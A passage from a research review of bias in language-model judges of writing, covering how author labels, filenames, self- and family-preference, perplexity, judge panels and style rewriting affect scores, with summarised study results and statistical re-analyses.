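Judges also respond to labels when they see only one text. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) took three Italian fairy tales that ChatGPT had written in Dahl's style and attributed each in turn to a human, an AI, and a human working with an AI. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1) each filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of tale and label, for a total of 3,600.

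These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Scale | Human label | Human and AI | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 1–7 | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting | 1–7 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize | 1–5 | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools | 1–5 | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The human label added 0.42 points for beauty and 0.74 for the chance of a prize. The prize effect is by far the larger, because its scale is also shorter. Prize juries may well be reluctant to reward a machine, so a model that lowers its prize score for that reason could be making a sound prediction rather than showing bias. That reasoning doesn't justify the difference in beauty scores, since the words were identical.

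Labels made little difference to the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether a tale contained violence. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that the models can answer these questions by applying definite criteria, which leaves less room for the author's identity to influence them. But the labels did affect the verdicts on Queneau's missing "e", so a definite criterion does not always prevent that influence.

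Without an unlabeled condition, we can't tell whether the human label raised the scores or the AI label lowered them. Although there are many questionnaires, they are repeated answers from four models about three tales, so they measure those models' habits precisely but provide little evidence about other kinds of fiction.

The evidence that people penalize a single story in this way is mixed. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or with no author given. The labels had no reliable effect on average ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. However, the University of Michigan's business school reports that Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans found that readers penalized creative writing when they learned that AI was involved. People may react more strongly when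 they see both labels together, as in the Queneau experiment.

### "Your own selection"

A label can also identify the work as the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with selections of story ideas instead of written stories. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style, and had each model choose the 20 most useful, 30 times. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no selection showed the writing style of the model that made it.

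In the blind condition, the researchers found no reliable self-preference once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They then paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. Each selection appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Neither label named a model, so a company's reputation could not affect the scores.

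Judges scored selections labeled as their own 0.43 points higher on average than the same selections labeled as another model's. Whether the judge had actually made the selections changed the scores by only 0.02 points. All ten judges favored the "own" label, but in different ways. Compared with its blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 0.28 points more to work labeled as its own and hardly changed its scores for the rest. GPT-5.5 hardly changed its scores for work labeled as its own but took 0.34 points off work labeled as another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores for work labeled as its own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

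This doesn't conflict with the preference for human labels, because both labels in this experiment referred to language models. It remains unknown whether a judge would score "your own selection" above work labeled as human.

The effect is weaker and less uniform for ordinary text. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals and found that the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the one for feasibility by 0.12 points. They have not tested finished stories.

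### An author's name in a filename

In late October 2026, the economist Sergey Popov tested a much less obvious label, the filename (*Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov 2026). He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer. The filename was either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times.

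With the three machine names, GPT's scores averaged 0.09 points lower than its average for the plain filename and "Sergey". Gemini's were 0.20 points lower, and Claude's were 0.12 points higher. Popov's estimates imply that Claude scored the plain filename lowest and gave "Sergey" and the machine names about the same score, so its increase doesn't mean that it preferred machine authors.

The effect on some individual texts was larger than these averages. When the filename named a rival model, Claude scored the chess overview 0.77 points higher than under the plain filename, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. With only four texts, it is hard to tell why the effects differed.

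Popov then had models from the same three developers write 90 essays, reports and academic texts, which the judges scored 12 times under each of eight filenames. This time, all three judges gave texts lower scores under machine names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. The text itself affected scores more than the filename did. Under the plain filename, GPT scored texts by its own developer's model 0.34 points higher than expected from the other scores, Gemini scored its own developer's 0.55 points higher, and Claude scored its own developer's 0.28 points lower.

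None of the texts was fiction. Popov put the filenames in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In his small check with one text, uploading the file directly changed both the scores and the effect of the label.

### Keeping the author out of the test

A leaked label can bias a test in either direction. If human and machine stories have their true labels, the judge's bias against the machine label can hide a preference for machine prose. A human name on machine text may make the judge's preference for the prose look stronger than it is. This could have happened with the Tang-style poems, whose prompts named the imitated poets. A program that asks a model to grade "your own" draft can also produce apparent self-preference, even if the model doesn't favor its own prose.

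A blind test needs neutral filenames and prompts that don't mention authors or AI. Researchers should also remove bylines, translators' credits and remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version", which Haverals and Martin deleted from the machine texts. The human texts should also be unfamiliar to the judge, because it can recognize a famous passage even without the author's name.

Even without a label, the style of a text can suggest who wrote it. The model judges of the five-sentence stories usually guessed the author correctly, yet they still favored the machine stories. At least for those judges, a suspicion of machine authorship seems to count against a story much less than an explicit label does.

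Researchers can test whether labels affect a particular judge by giving it the same texts with true labels, swapped labels and no labels. They should look at the results for each text as well as the average, because Popov's judges sometimes raised their rating of one text and lowered their rating of another in response to the same name.

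## Whether judges favor their own model or model writing in general

A judge that picks a machine's text over a person's, even when neither is labeled, may favor machine writing in general or only writing by its own model or family. To tell which, researchers need several models to judge one another's texts as well as their own. Laurito and colleagues did this with descriptions of films, academic papers and products. The film summaries are the closest to fiction.

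### Plot summaries by five models

The human texts were 250 randomly selected film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) each wrote a summary of every film. The same five models then acted as judges. Each read a human summary and a machine summary of the same film and chose which film to recommend for purchase, then repeated the choice with the texts in the opposite order.

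Thirteen research assistants provided the human baseline, with six for each kind of text. They didn't know which descriptions were by machines, and they judged only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine version:

| Texts | Machine writer | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |
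| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |

The evidence that models prefer machine-written text is strong for products and weak for films. People also leaned toward the machine-written film summaries, and they chose GPT-3.5's summaries as often as the models did. Each category had six readers, so a 12-point difference could easily come from which readers were chosen. Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary.

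The models also had less source material for the films than for the other texts. For each product, they received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, and for each paper they received the full text without its abstract. For each film, they received only the title and year, so they had to reproduce the plot from their training data or invent one. A judge that preferred the machine summary may have preferred its plot as well as its prose.

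The judges were also choosing a film, not a piece of writing. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the "stylistic regularities" of machine prose may produce a halo effect, in which a judge's liking for the description carries over to the thing described. It calls this a mistake because an advertisement's style is poor evidence about the product. A judge of fiction is supposed to respond to the prose, so a liking for machine prose would be a mistake only if readers did not share it.

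A 2024 version of the paper by Laurito and colleagues had the heading "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", which suggests self-preference. The journal version's title refers only to a preference for text by language models. The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so the data can show which description is more accurate.

### Separating the writer, the judge and the match between them

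In October 2026, Żatuchin rebuilt the results as three tables, each with five writers and five judges, from 21,828 valid choices in the public data. Each cell gives the share of choices in which judge *j* picked writer *i*'s text over the human one. The re-analysis treats that share as a sum:

share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [i = j] + error

Here μ is the overall average. The writer term aᵢ is how much more often judges choose writer *i*'s text, and the judge term bⱼ is how much more often judge *j* chooses machine text, whoever wrote it. The bracket equals 1 when a judge reads its own model's text and 0 otherwise, so γ is how much more often a judge chooses its own model's text, beyond what the other terms predict.

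In a complete table, γ is the average of the five cells in which a model judges itself minus the average of the other 20. This is the own-model excess from the invented example with models A and B. Each model appears once as a writer and once as a judge among the five self-judging cells, so a model that writes well or favors machine text in general does not raise γ.

To test whether chance could produce the premium, Żatuchin calculated γ for all 120 ways to match the five judges with the five writers. If judges treat their own text like anyone else's, it should not matter which judge is matched with which writer. The p-value is the share of matchings with a premium at least as large as the one from the true matching.

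The real matching is one of the 120, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. The invented table had only two models, and so only two possible matchings, so its p-value could not fall below 0.5 however large the excess was.

These are the results:

| Texts | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Premium (γ) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film summaries | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 |
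| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Product descriptions | 0.788 | 0.775 | 0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 |
| All three | | | 0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 |

Judges chose their own model's text about two percentage points more often than the other terms predict (a pooled premium of 0.019). The interval includes zero, and its upper end is below five points. A model's own judge chose its text more often than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time, so the judges shared almost all of the preference for those descriptions.

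The self-preference premium of 5.4 points is much smaller than the gaps between models and people on products, which were 37 and 53 points, but the gaps for films were 12 and −1 points. For the film texts, which are the most like fiction, self-preference could therefore be about as large as the models' shared preference for machine-written text.

### Why the film result is uncertain

Eight of the 120 matchings gave a film premium at least as large as the real one, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. GPT-3.5 contributed much of the noise. It gave no valid choice in 108 to 142 of the 500 trials for each writer's film summaries. When Laurito and colleagues repeated its judgments of GPT-4's summaries, the machine's share was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70.

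A standard regression makes the film premium look highly significant, but it treats every choice as a separate observation. When a judge's behavior shifts from one run to the next, all the choices in a cell shift together, so 500 choices do not provide 500 independent pieces of evidence. The film shares varied around the predictions 7.4 times as much as they would if chance affected only individual choices. Żatuchin therefore relies on the matching test, which treats each cell as one observation.

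A judge's position bias can also look like a dislike of its own writing. Llama chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, but the order of the texts decided 72% of those comparisons, compared with 26% in Żatuchin's comparison cells. When Llama picked the same text in both orders, it picked its own description 83% of the time. However, across the four sets of cells with enough information to check, order affected judgments of a model's own text about as often as judgments of other text.

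Żatuchin also simulated how large a premium the experiment could have detected. If the true premium were 0.05, the pooled test would detect it 97% of the time, but the film test only 42%. The premium would have to be at least 0.034 in the pooled data, and 0.085 for films, to be detected 80% of the time. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against a general premium of 0.05, but not against a premium of that size for films.

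Collecting more choices from the same five models would help little. With *k* models and *n* choices per cell,

standard error of γ = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n)/(k − 1)]

where *p* is a typical share and σ is the variation between cells that extra choices do not reduce. Using Żatuchin's values for a future study (σ = 0.037 and *p* = 0.7), five models with 200 choices per cell give a standard error of 0.025. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per cell lowers it to 0.019. Eight models with 200 choices per cell also reach 0.019, with 12,800 choices in total instead of 75,000. The 14 models that judged one another's versions of Queneau's styles could fill an even larger table, though with only about 30 blind choices per cell.

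Żatuchin limits the conclusion to the five models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a business interest. If models share a taste, one text can appeal to all of them, whereas strong self-preference would require a different text for each. The underlying counts are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

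### Favoring relatives

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same developer, so the tables also show how each judged the other's text. The pooled estimate is −0.022, slightly against the other model's text. It uses only two cells from each table, too few to rule out a preference of several points for text from the same developer's models.

Awuni and colleagues had more related models to compare, from four openly available families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from every family compared answers to 194 general chatbot requests, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own answers.

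For each family, the researchers compared the scores its answers received from its own judge and from the other three judges, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 with the Qwen judge and 0.544 with the others. Yi's averaged 0.497 with the Yi judge and 0.421 with the others. The family preference, which is the difference between the two averages, is 0.076 in both cases, even though Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

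As in the invented example, comparing one judge's scores for different writers would have been misleading. That method gives a self-preference of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. With the writer held fixed, judges from all four families favored their own family's writing, by an average of 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

The same-family effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality. Two researchers compared some of the answers blind, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model changed the coefficient for belonging to the same family from 0.370 to 0.382. The two researchers often disagreed, though, so their verdicts may have missed smaller differences in quality.

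The judges were also inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed. A weak preference for one answer cannot explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its favorite with probability *p* each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Gemma's verdicts conflicted 78.8% of the time, so the order must often have determined its choice. Awuni and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those comparisons.

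*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, with human preferences for each pair. The researchers measured how much more a judge favored a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. A positive result means that the judge favored the related model's answers more than both people and the unrelated judges did.

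In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related writer, the judge favored that writer by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for GPT-4's answers. In the only two pairings where a model judged its own answers, GPT-4o mini favored its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 disfavored its own by 3.2.

GPT-4o mini also disfavored GPT-4's answers by 7.0 points, so it did not favor everything from its developer. But GPT-4's answers were all in English and GPT-4o mini's were all in other languages, which may partly explain the difference.

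The preference was larger for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7). Family preference could well appear in judgments of fiction too, because they depend heavily on impressions like overall quality and naturalness.

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges on a task closer to fiction. Large versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen compared pieces of feedback on stories and chose the one that would help the writer more. Much of the feedback came from smaller versions of the same models. Stahl and colleagues calculated how much more often each judge chose feedback from its own model family than the other two judges chose feedback from that family.

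Awuni and colleagues had used the same generation of these three model families, so we can compare the results:

| Family | General requests (Awuni and colleagues) | Feedback on stories (Stahl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 points | 3.80 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 points | 2.63 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 points | −2.78 points |

Every estimate is lower for story feedback than for general requests, and Qwen's changes direction. Some of the change may be noise, and Stahl and colleagues do not report the uncertainty in their figures. The writers also differed, because some of the story feedback came from models that the researchers had trained further. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model family's score on general requests also holds for fiction.

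The matching test can also detect a large premium when one exists. Żatuchin applied it to a table from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. The premium for a judge's own passage was 0.148. When Żatuchin added a term for family preference, the estimates were 0.203 for a model's own passage and 0.163 for one by another model in the same family. But a model's passage repeats information already in the model, so the premium may reflect agreement on the facts instead of a preference for the writing.

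### Holding quality constant

A judge may also choose its own text because that text is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and the researchers paired those whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

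Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, and the researchers measured how often it chose that answer in both orders. They also measured how often it chose a designated target answer in both orders when other models had written both answers, and subtracted this rate from the first.

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, a bias of 30.7 points toward itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Seven of the 20 were poor judges in general, choosing the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time.

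The average bias across all 20 models is less than two points because the positive and negative biases nearly cancel out. Individual judges can therefore have large biases even when the pooled premium is near zero, as it is in Żatuchin's study. In Żatuchin's tables, though, the variation left over after fitting the statistical model was typically only three to six points per cell, so a bias as large as LongCat's is unlikely among those five models.

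Yang and colleagues do not fully separate bias from quality. A person may not find two answers equally good even if GPT-5 and Gemini score them equally. The researchers checked this with three human experts, who agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Their baseline also doesn't show whether other judges preferred LongCat's answers. If all 20 models did, LongCat's choices would reflect a common taste, as in the product experiment, where GPT-4 did well with every judge.

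A judge that accepts its own wrong answer might also accept anyone else's wrong answer to the same problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg and colleagues, controls for this. According to Żatuchin, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained after this control.

An answer key gives a more direct way to separate bias from correct judgment. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer in 70 of 100 disagreements about arithmetic, and in 60 of those 70 its answer is right and the other is wrong. Only the remaining ten choices could be evidence of bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, used tasks with checkable answers. According to Żatuchin, it concluded that when strong judges preferred their own answers on such tasks, the preference was mostly justified because those answers were right.

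Fiction has no answer key, so a program can't tell whether a judge was justified in choosing its own story. Human readers could decide, but the answer would depend on which readers were asked. In the imitation experiment, a judge that chose its own prompted excerpt would often have agreed with the lay readers and disagreed with the experts.

Pairing stories of equal quality could still work if readers scored them. Researchers could pair stories that a particular group of readers rated equally and test whether each judge consistently picked the one it wrote. Each story would need many readers, because two stories can easily get the same average score from two or three people by chance.

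### Whether judges recognize their own writing

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. In 2024 experiments with three models and summaries, they linked a model's self-preference to its ability to identify its own text. For recognition to cause self-preference, a judge must be able to identify its own text, and doing so must affect the score it gives.

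Chae and colleagues' experiment, which used the label "your own selection", suggests that telling judges a selection is their own can affect their scores. But the judges had written none of the prose in the selections, so the experiment could not test whether they recognize their own writing.

The evidence that judges can identify their own text is weaker. Żatuchin cites later studies by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment favored answers from related models without seeing their own. They might have mistaken those answers for their own, but they could also have favored familiar writing habits, or text they found easy to predict, without identifying an author.

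### What a panel of judges can fix

Developers often use several judges to reduce the bias of any one of them. Suppose that readers split evenly between a story by model A and a story by a person. Suppose also that three judges from different developers share a preference for machine writing that raises the machine story's share by 20 percentage points, and that judge A adds another 6 because its own model wrote the story. Judge A then picks the machine story 76% of the time and the other two pick it 70% of the time, for an average of 72%.

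Using a panel reduces the effect of self-preference from 6 points to 2, but it doesn't change the 20-point preference the judges share. Adding more judges with the same taste would reduce the self-preference effect further, and removing judge A would eliminate it, but the shared preference would remain.

A panel with one judge from each competing developer may be roughly fair among the models, since each model has one judge from its own developer, but a human author has no such judge. If there are three judges and each favors its own model by 6 points, self-preference alone gives each model an average advantage of 2 points over the human, in addition to whatever it gains from the judges' shared preference for machine writing.

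Which judges are on a panel can change the winner. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of comparisons came out differently when one judge belonged to the same model family as one of the two writers than when the panel was balanced across the four families. They recommend reporting how the results change with different panels.

Instructions can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the measured bias by an average of 31.5%. They did not test this method on fiction, where these qualities may be harder to separate.

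Voting improves some judgments. Stahl and colleagues found that the majority vote of three judges matched human ratings of story feedback better than any single judge did. A vote can cancel mistakes that judges make independently, such as random errors or one judge's preference for texts in a certain position.

*PRIMEAPE* found limits to combining judges' votes. Mikhailov and colleagues scored how well each judge reproduced human preferences, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, better than four of its members but slightly worse than the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 49.4. Panels of nine and twelve judges did worse.

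These five judges came from five different developers, yet they agreed with one another more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). When one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, and without the human preferences these mistakes would have looked like the panel's most reliable verdicts.

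## Whether judges reward text they find easy to predict

If judges reward text that they predict well, that could explain why they prefer their own text, related models' text and machine text in general. Their own writing should then benefit most and related models' writing somewhat less, while human writing should be at a disadvantage. This explanation began with an experiment on chatbot answers.

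### Votes on chatbot answers

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models that wrote the answers also acted as judges.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is its self-preference score.

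Noise in the human votes could produce a score that high without any bias. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs and that people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. People would then vote for GPT-4 in 86% of pairs, close to the actual 88%. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of those votes but only 32% of the votes for the other answer, because most of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, so its score would be 0.67. The same arithmetic gives a negative score to a model whose answers are usually worse, and three of the eight judges had negative scores.

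To test whether predictability affects judges' choices, the researchers calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose answer A within each group. If predictable answers are simply better, judges and people should choose them equally often.

Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Koala 13B and an OpenAssistant model favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency, and the paper is inconsistent about Dolly, the sixth judge. The researchers later added versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which also responded to perplexity more than people did.

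Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs written by two other models. At the same perplexity difference, four of the six original judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have little effect on their choices beyond that of perplexity.

This is good evidence that judges tend to overrate text they predict well, but it does not show that the predictability causes the overrating. The researchers left GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, out of the perplexity analysis because they could not obtain its probabilities. Models wrote both answers in every pair, so no judge compared machine writing with human writing, and the experiment did not test fiction. On the Reddit stories, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose across the whole collection, but not among the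 machine stories alone.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. This may be because such a disclaimer is easy for GPT-4 to predict, but a preference for its own habits of style would explain the result equally well.

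### How much perplexity explains

Awuni and colleagues measured predictability in their experiment with four model families. Answers from a judge's own family were much easier for it to predict, with an average log probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4).

Before the researchers accounted for predictability, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher if it came from a model in the judge's family. Afterwards the increase was about 12%, which was still statistically significant. On the scale of the statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%.

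This result doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of family preference, because a common cause could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, as Awuni and colleagues point out. They also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer, which in a story might cover little more than the opening paragraph.

Perplexity explained less when judges compared answers in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language. Most judges leaned toward the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language.

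The researchers tested whether the judges favored English only because it was easier for them to predict. For M-Prometheus, a specialist multilingual judge, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same perplexity difference, it was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to the statistical model improved the model's predictions most for languages that are scarce in training data, such as Yoruba.

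Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity figures are noisy, and this noise would make perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because a model may split a Yoruba word into more tokens than an English one. Still, the result suggests that a judge can favor a familiar kind of text for reasons that perplexity does not capture.

### Comparing equally predictable outputs

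*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) tested whether self-preference remains when outputs are equally predictable. Judges answered yes-or-no questions about outputs from three kinds of task, such as whether a response avoided commas or a program passed a particular test. Software could check the answers for instruction-following and code. For health advice, the researchers used the majority verdict of five models.

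They counted how often the judge wrongly passed an output on a criterion that the output had failed. Qwen 3 4B, for example, wrongly passed its own programs on 28.8% of the tests they had failed, compared with 13.0% for programs by unrelated models. The ratio of the two rates is 2.21, and a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference.

For nine judges, the researchers sorted all the outputs into quarters by how predictable the judge found them. The judges' own outputs rarely fell outside the most predictable quarter, so only that quarter gave reliable results. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split its own outputs by the answer:

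| Task | All outputs | Most predictable quarter | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health advice | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The "All outputs" column is a simple average of the nine judges' published ratios. The other columns pool the judges' verdicts, so comparisons with the first column are rough.

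The coding result is the best evidence that predictability does not fully explain self-preference. Even among the most predictable outputs, judges were 48% more likely to excuse a failure in their own code, with a 95% interval from 10% to 161%. The ratio of 1.03 for health advice adds little, because these nine judges showed no self-preference on average to begin with. The instruction-following result fits the predictability explanation, since the small self-preference disappears in the most predictable quarter of outputs.

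A quarter of the outputs also covers a wide range of perplexity, so a judge's own code may still be more predictable than the other code in the same quarter. In that case, the 1.48 would still include some of the effect of perplexity.

The coding ratio differed much more by whether the judge claimed the code as its own, at 1.88 for code it claimed and 0.72 for code it did not. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that judges favor text they recognize. But the favorable verdict could come first, since a judge may be more willing to claim a program it thinks works. Length may matter too. Across all 12 judges in the study, the coding ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest.

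A judge may also overrate its own code for a reason that doesn't apply to fiction. A model that misunderstood a task when it wrote a program may misunderstand it again when it checks the program. Stories aren't tested for correctness, so this result is weak evidence of how a judge would treat its own fiction.

### Rewriting both texts in one style

If judges respond to style, self-preference should shrink when both answers have the same style. *Beyond the Surface* tested this on answers to general requests. Two models each judged their own answers against the other's, and a group of other models supplied reference verdicts. The paper measured self-preference as how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose its own answers than the reference did. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and the judges chose again.

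| Judge | New style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Self-preference fell by 30% to 61% but never disappeared. The researchers suggest that the content of the answers accounts for some of what remained.

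The fall does not prove that style was responsible, because rewriting also changes predictability. Once DeepSeek has reworded both answers, neither contains the words the judge would have chosen, so the judge's own answer probably loses much of its advantage in perplexity. The check that the answers kept their meaning was also weak. The researchers plotted numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting and found that the two clouds of points overlapped, which can happen even if many individual answers have changed in meaning.

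Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller changes. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, including fiction, and explained their choices. The models then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Replacing two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Human raters found the edited versions as good as the originals.

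Mahbub and Feng attribute this to recognition, but a synonym that the judge would not have chosen also makes the text less predictable. In another test, they had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should have made the rival's answer easier for the judge to predict, so if judges reward predictable text, self-preference should have fallen. Instead it rose, and judges became better at picking out their own answer. The researchers conclude that, with the difference in style gone, judges chose the answer they agreed with. The researchers did not report perplexities, so it remains an inference that paraphrasing made the rival's answer more predictable.

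The selections of story ideas that Chae and colleagues tested contained no prose by the judges. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers argue that a judge should therefore have found its own selections familiar, yet they detected no reliable self-preference in the blind condition. But a judge can find a set of ideas familiar without finding the wording predictable, and the researchers did not measure perplexity.

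### What rewriting would destroy in a story

An answer about how to remove a stain can still be useful after rewriting, because the instructions matter more than the wording. In fiction, the wording is much of what a reader judges. A rewrite in a uniform style would make the narrator's voice and the rhythm of the sentences less distinctive, make the characters sound more alike, and weaken the timing of a joke. It might also explain what the author deliberately left unsaid.

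Queneau's *Exercises in Style* is the extreme case because it tells the same story in 99 different styles. Rewriting them all in one style would leave 99 nearly identical texts, and a judge would have little to compare.

Rewriting creates another problem when a person wrote one of the stories. If a model rewrites both, the judge is comparing two pieces of machine prose, so the test can no longer measure a preference for machine prose, though it could still show whether the judge prefers the machine's plot. Using rewriting to correct for bias in a writing contest would mean judging the plots instead of the writing. Two-word edits change less of the text, but a poem or a five-sentence story may depend on those two words.

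### Predictable, familiar or well written

Low perplexity, a familiar machine style and fluent writing often occur together, which makes it easy to mistake one for another.

A sentence repeated 20 times has low perplexity but no merit. A famous passage by a human writer can also have low perplexity without any machine style, and a machine-written story with all the usual mannerisms can have high perplexity if it is full of invented names and unlikely events.

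Only readers can say whether they find a text fluent and enjoy it. A new story by a skilled writer can read smoothly even though its words are hard to predict. Many lay readers in the imitation experiment praised writing that flowed well, so a judge that rewards fluency may just have the same preference.

### A comparison that could separate them

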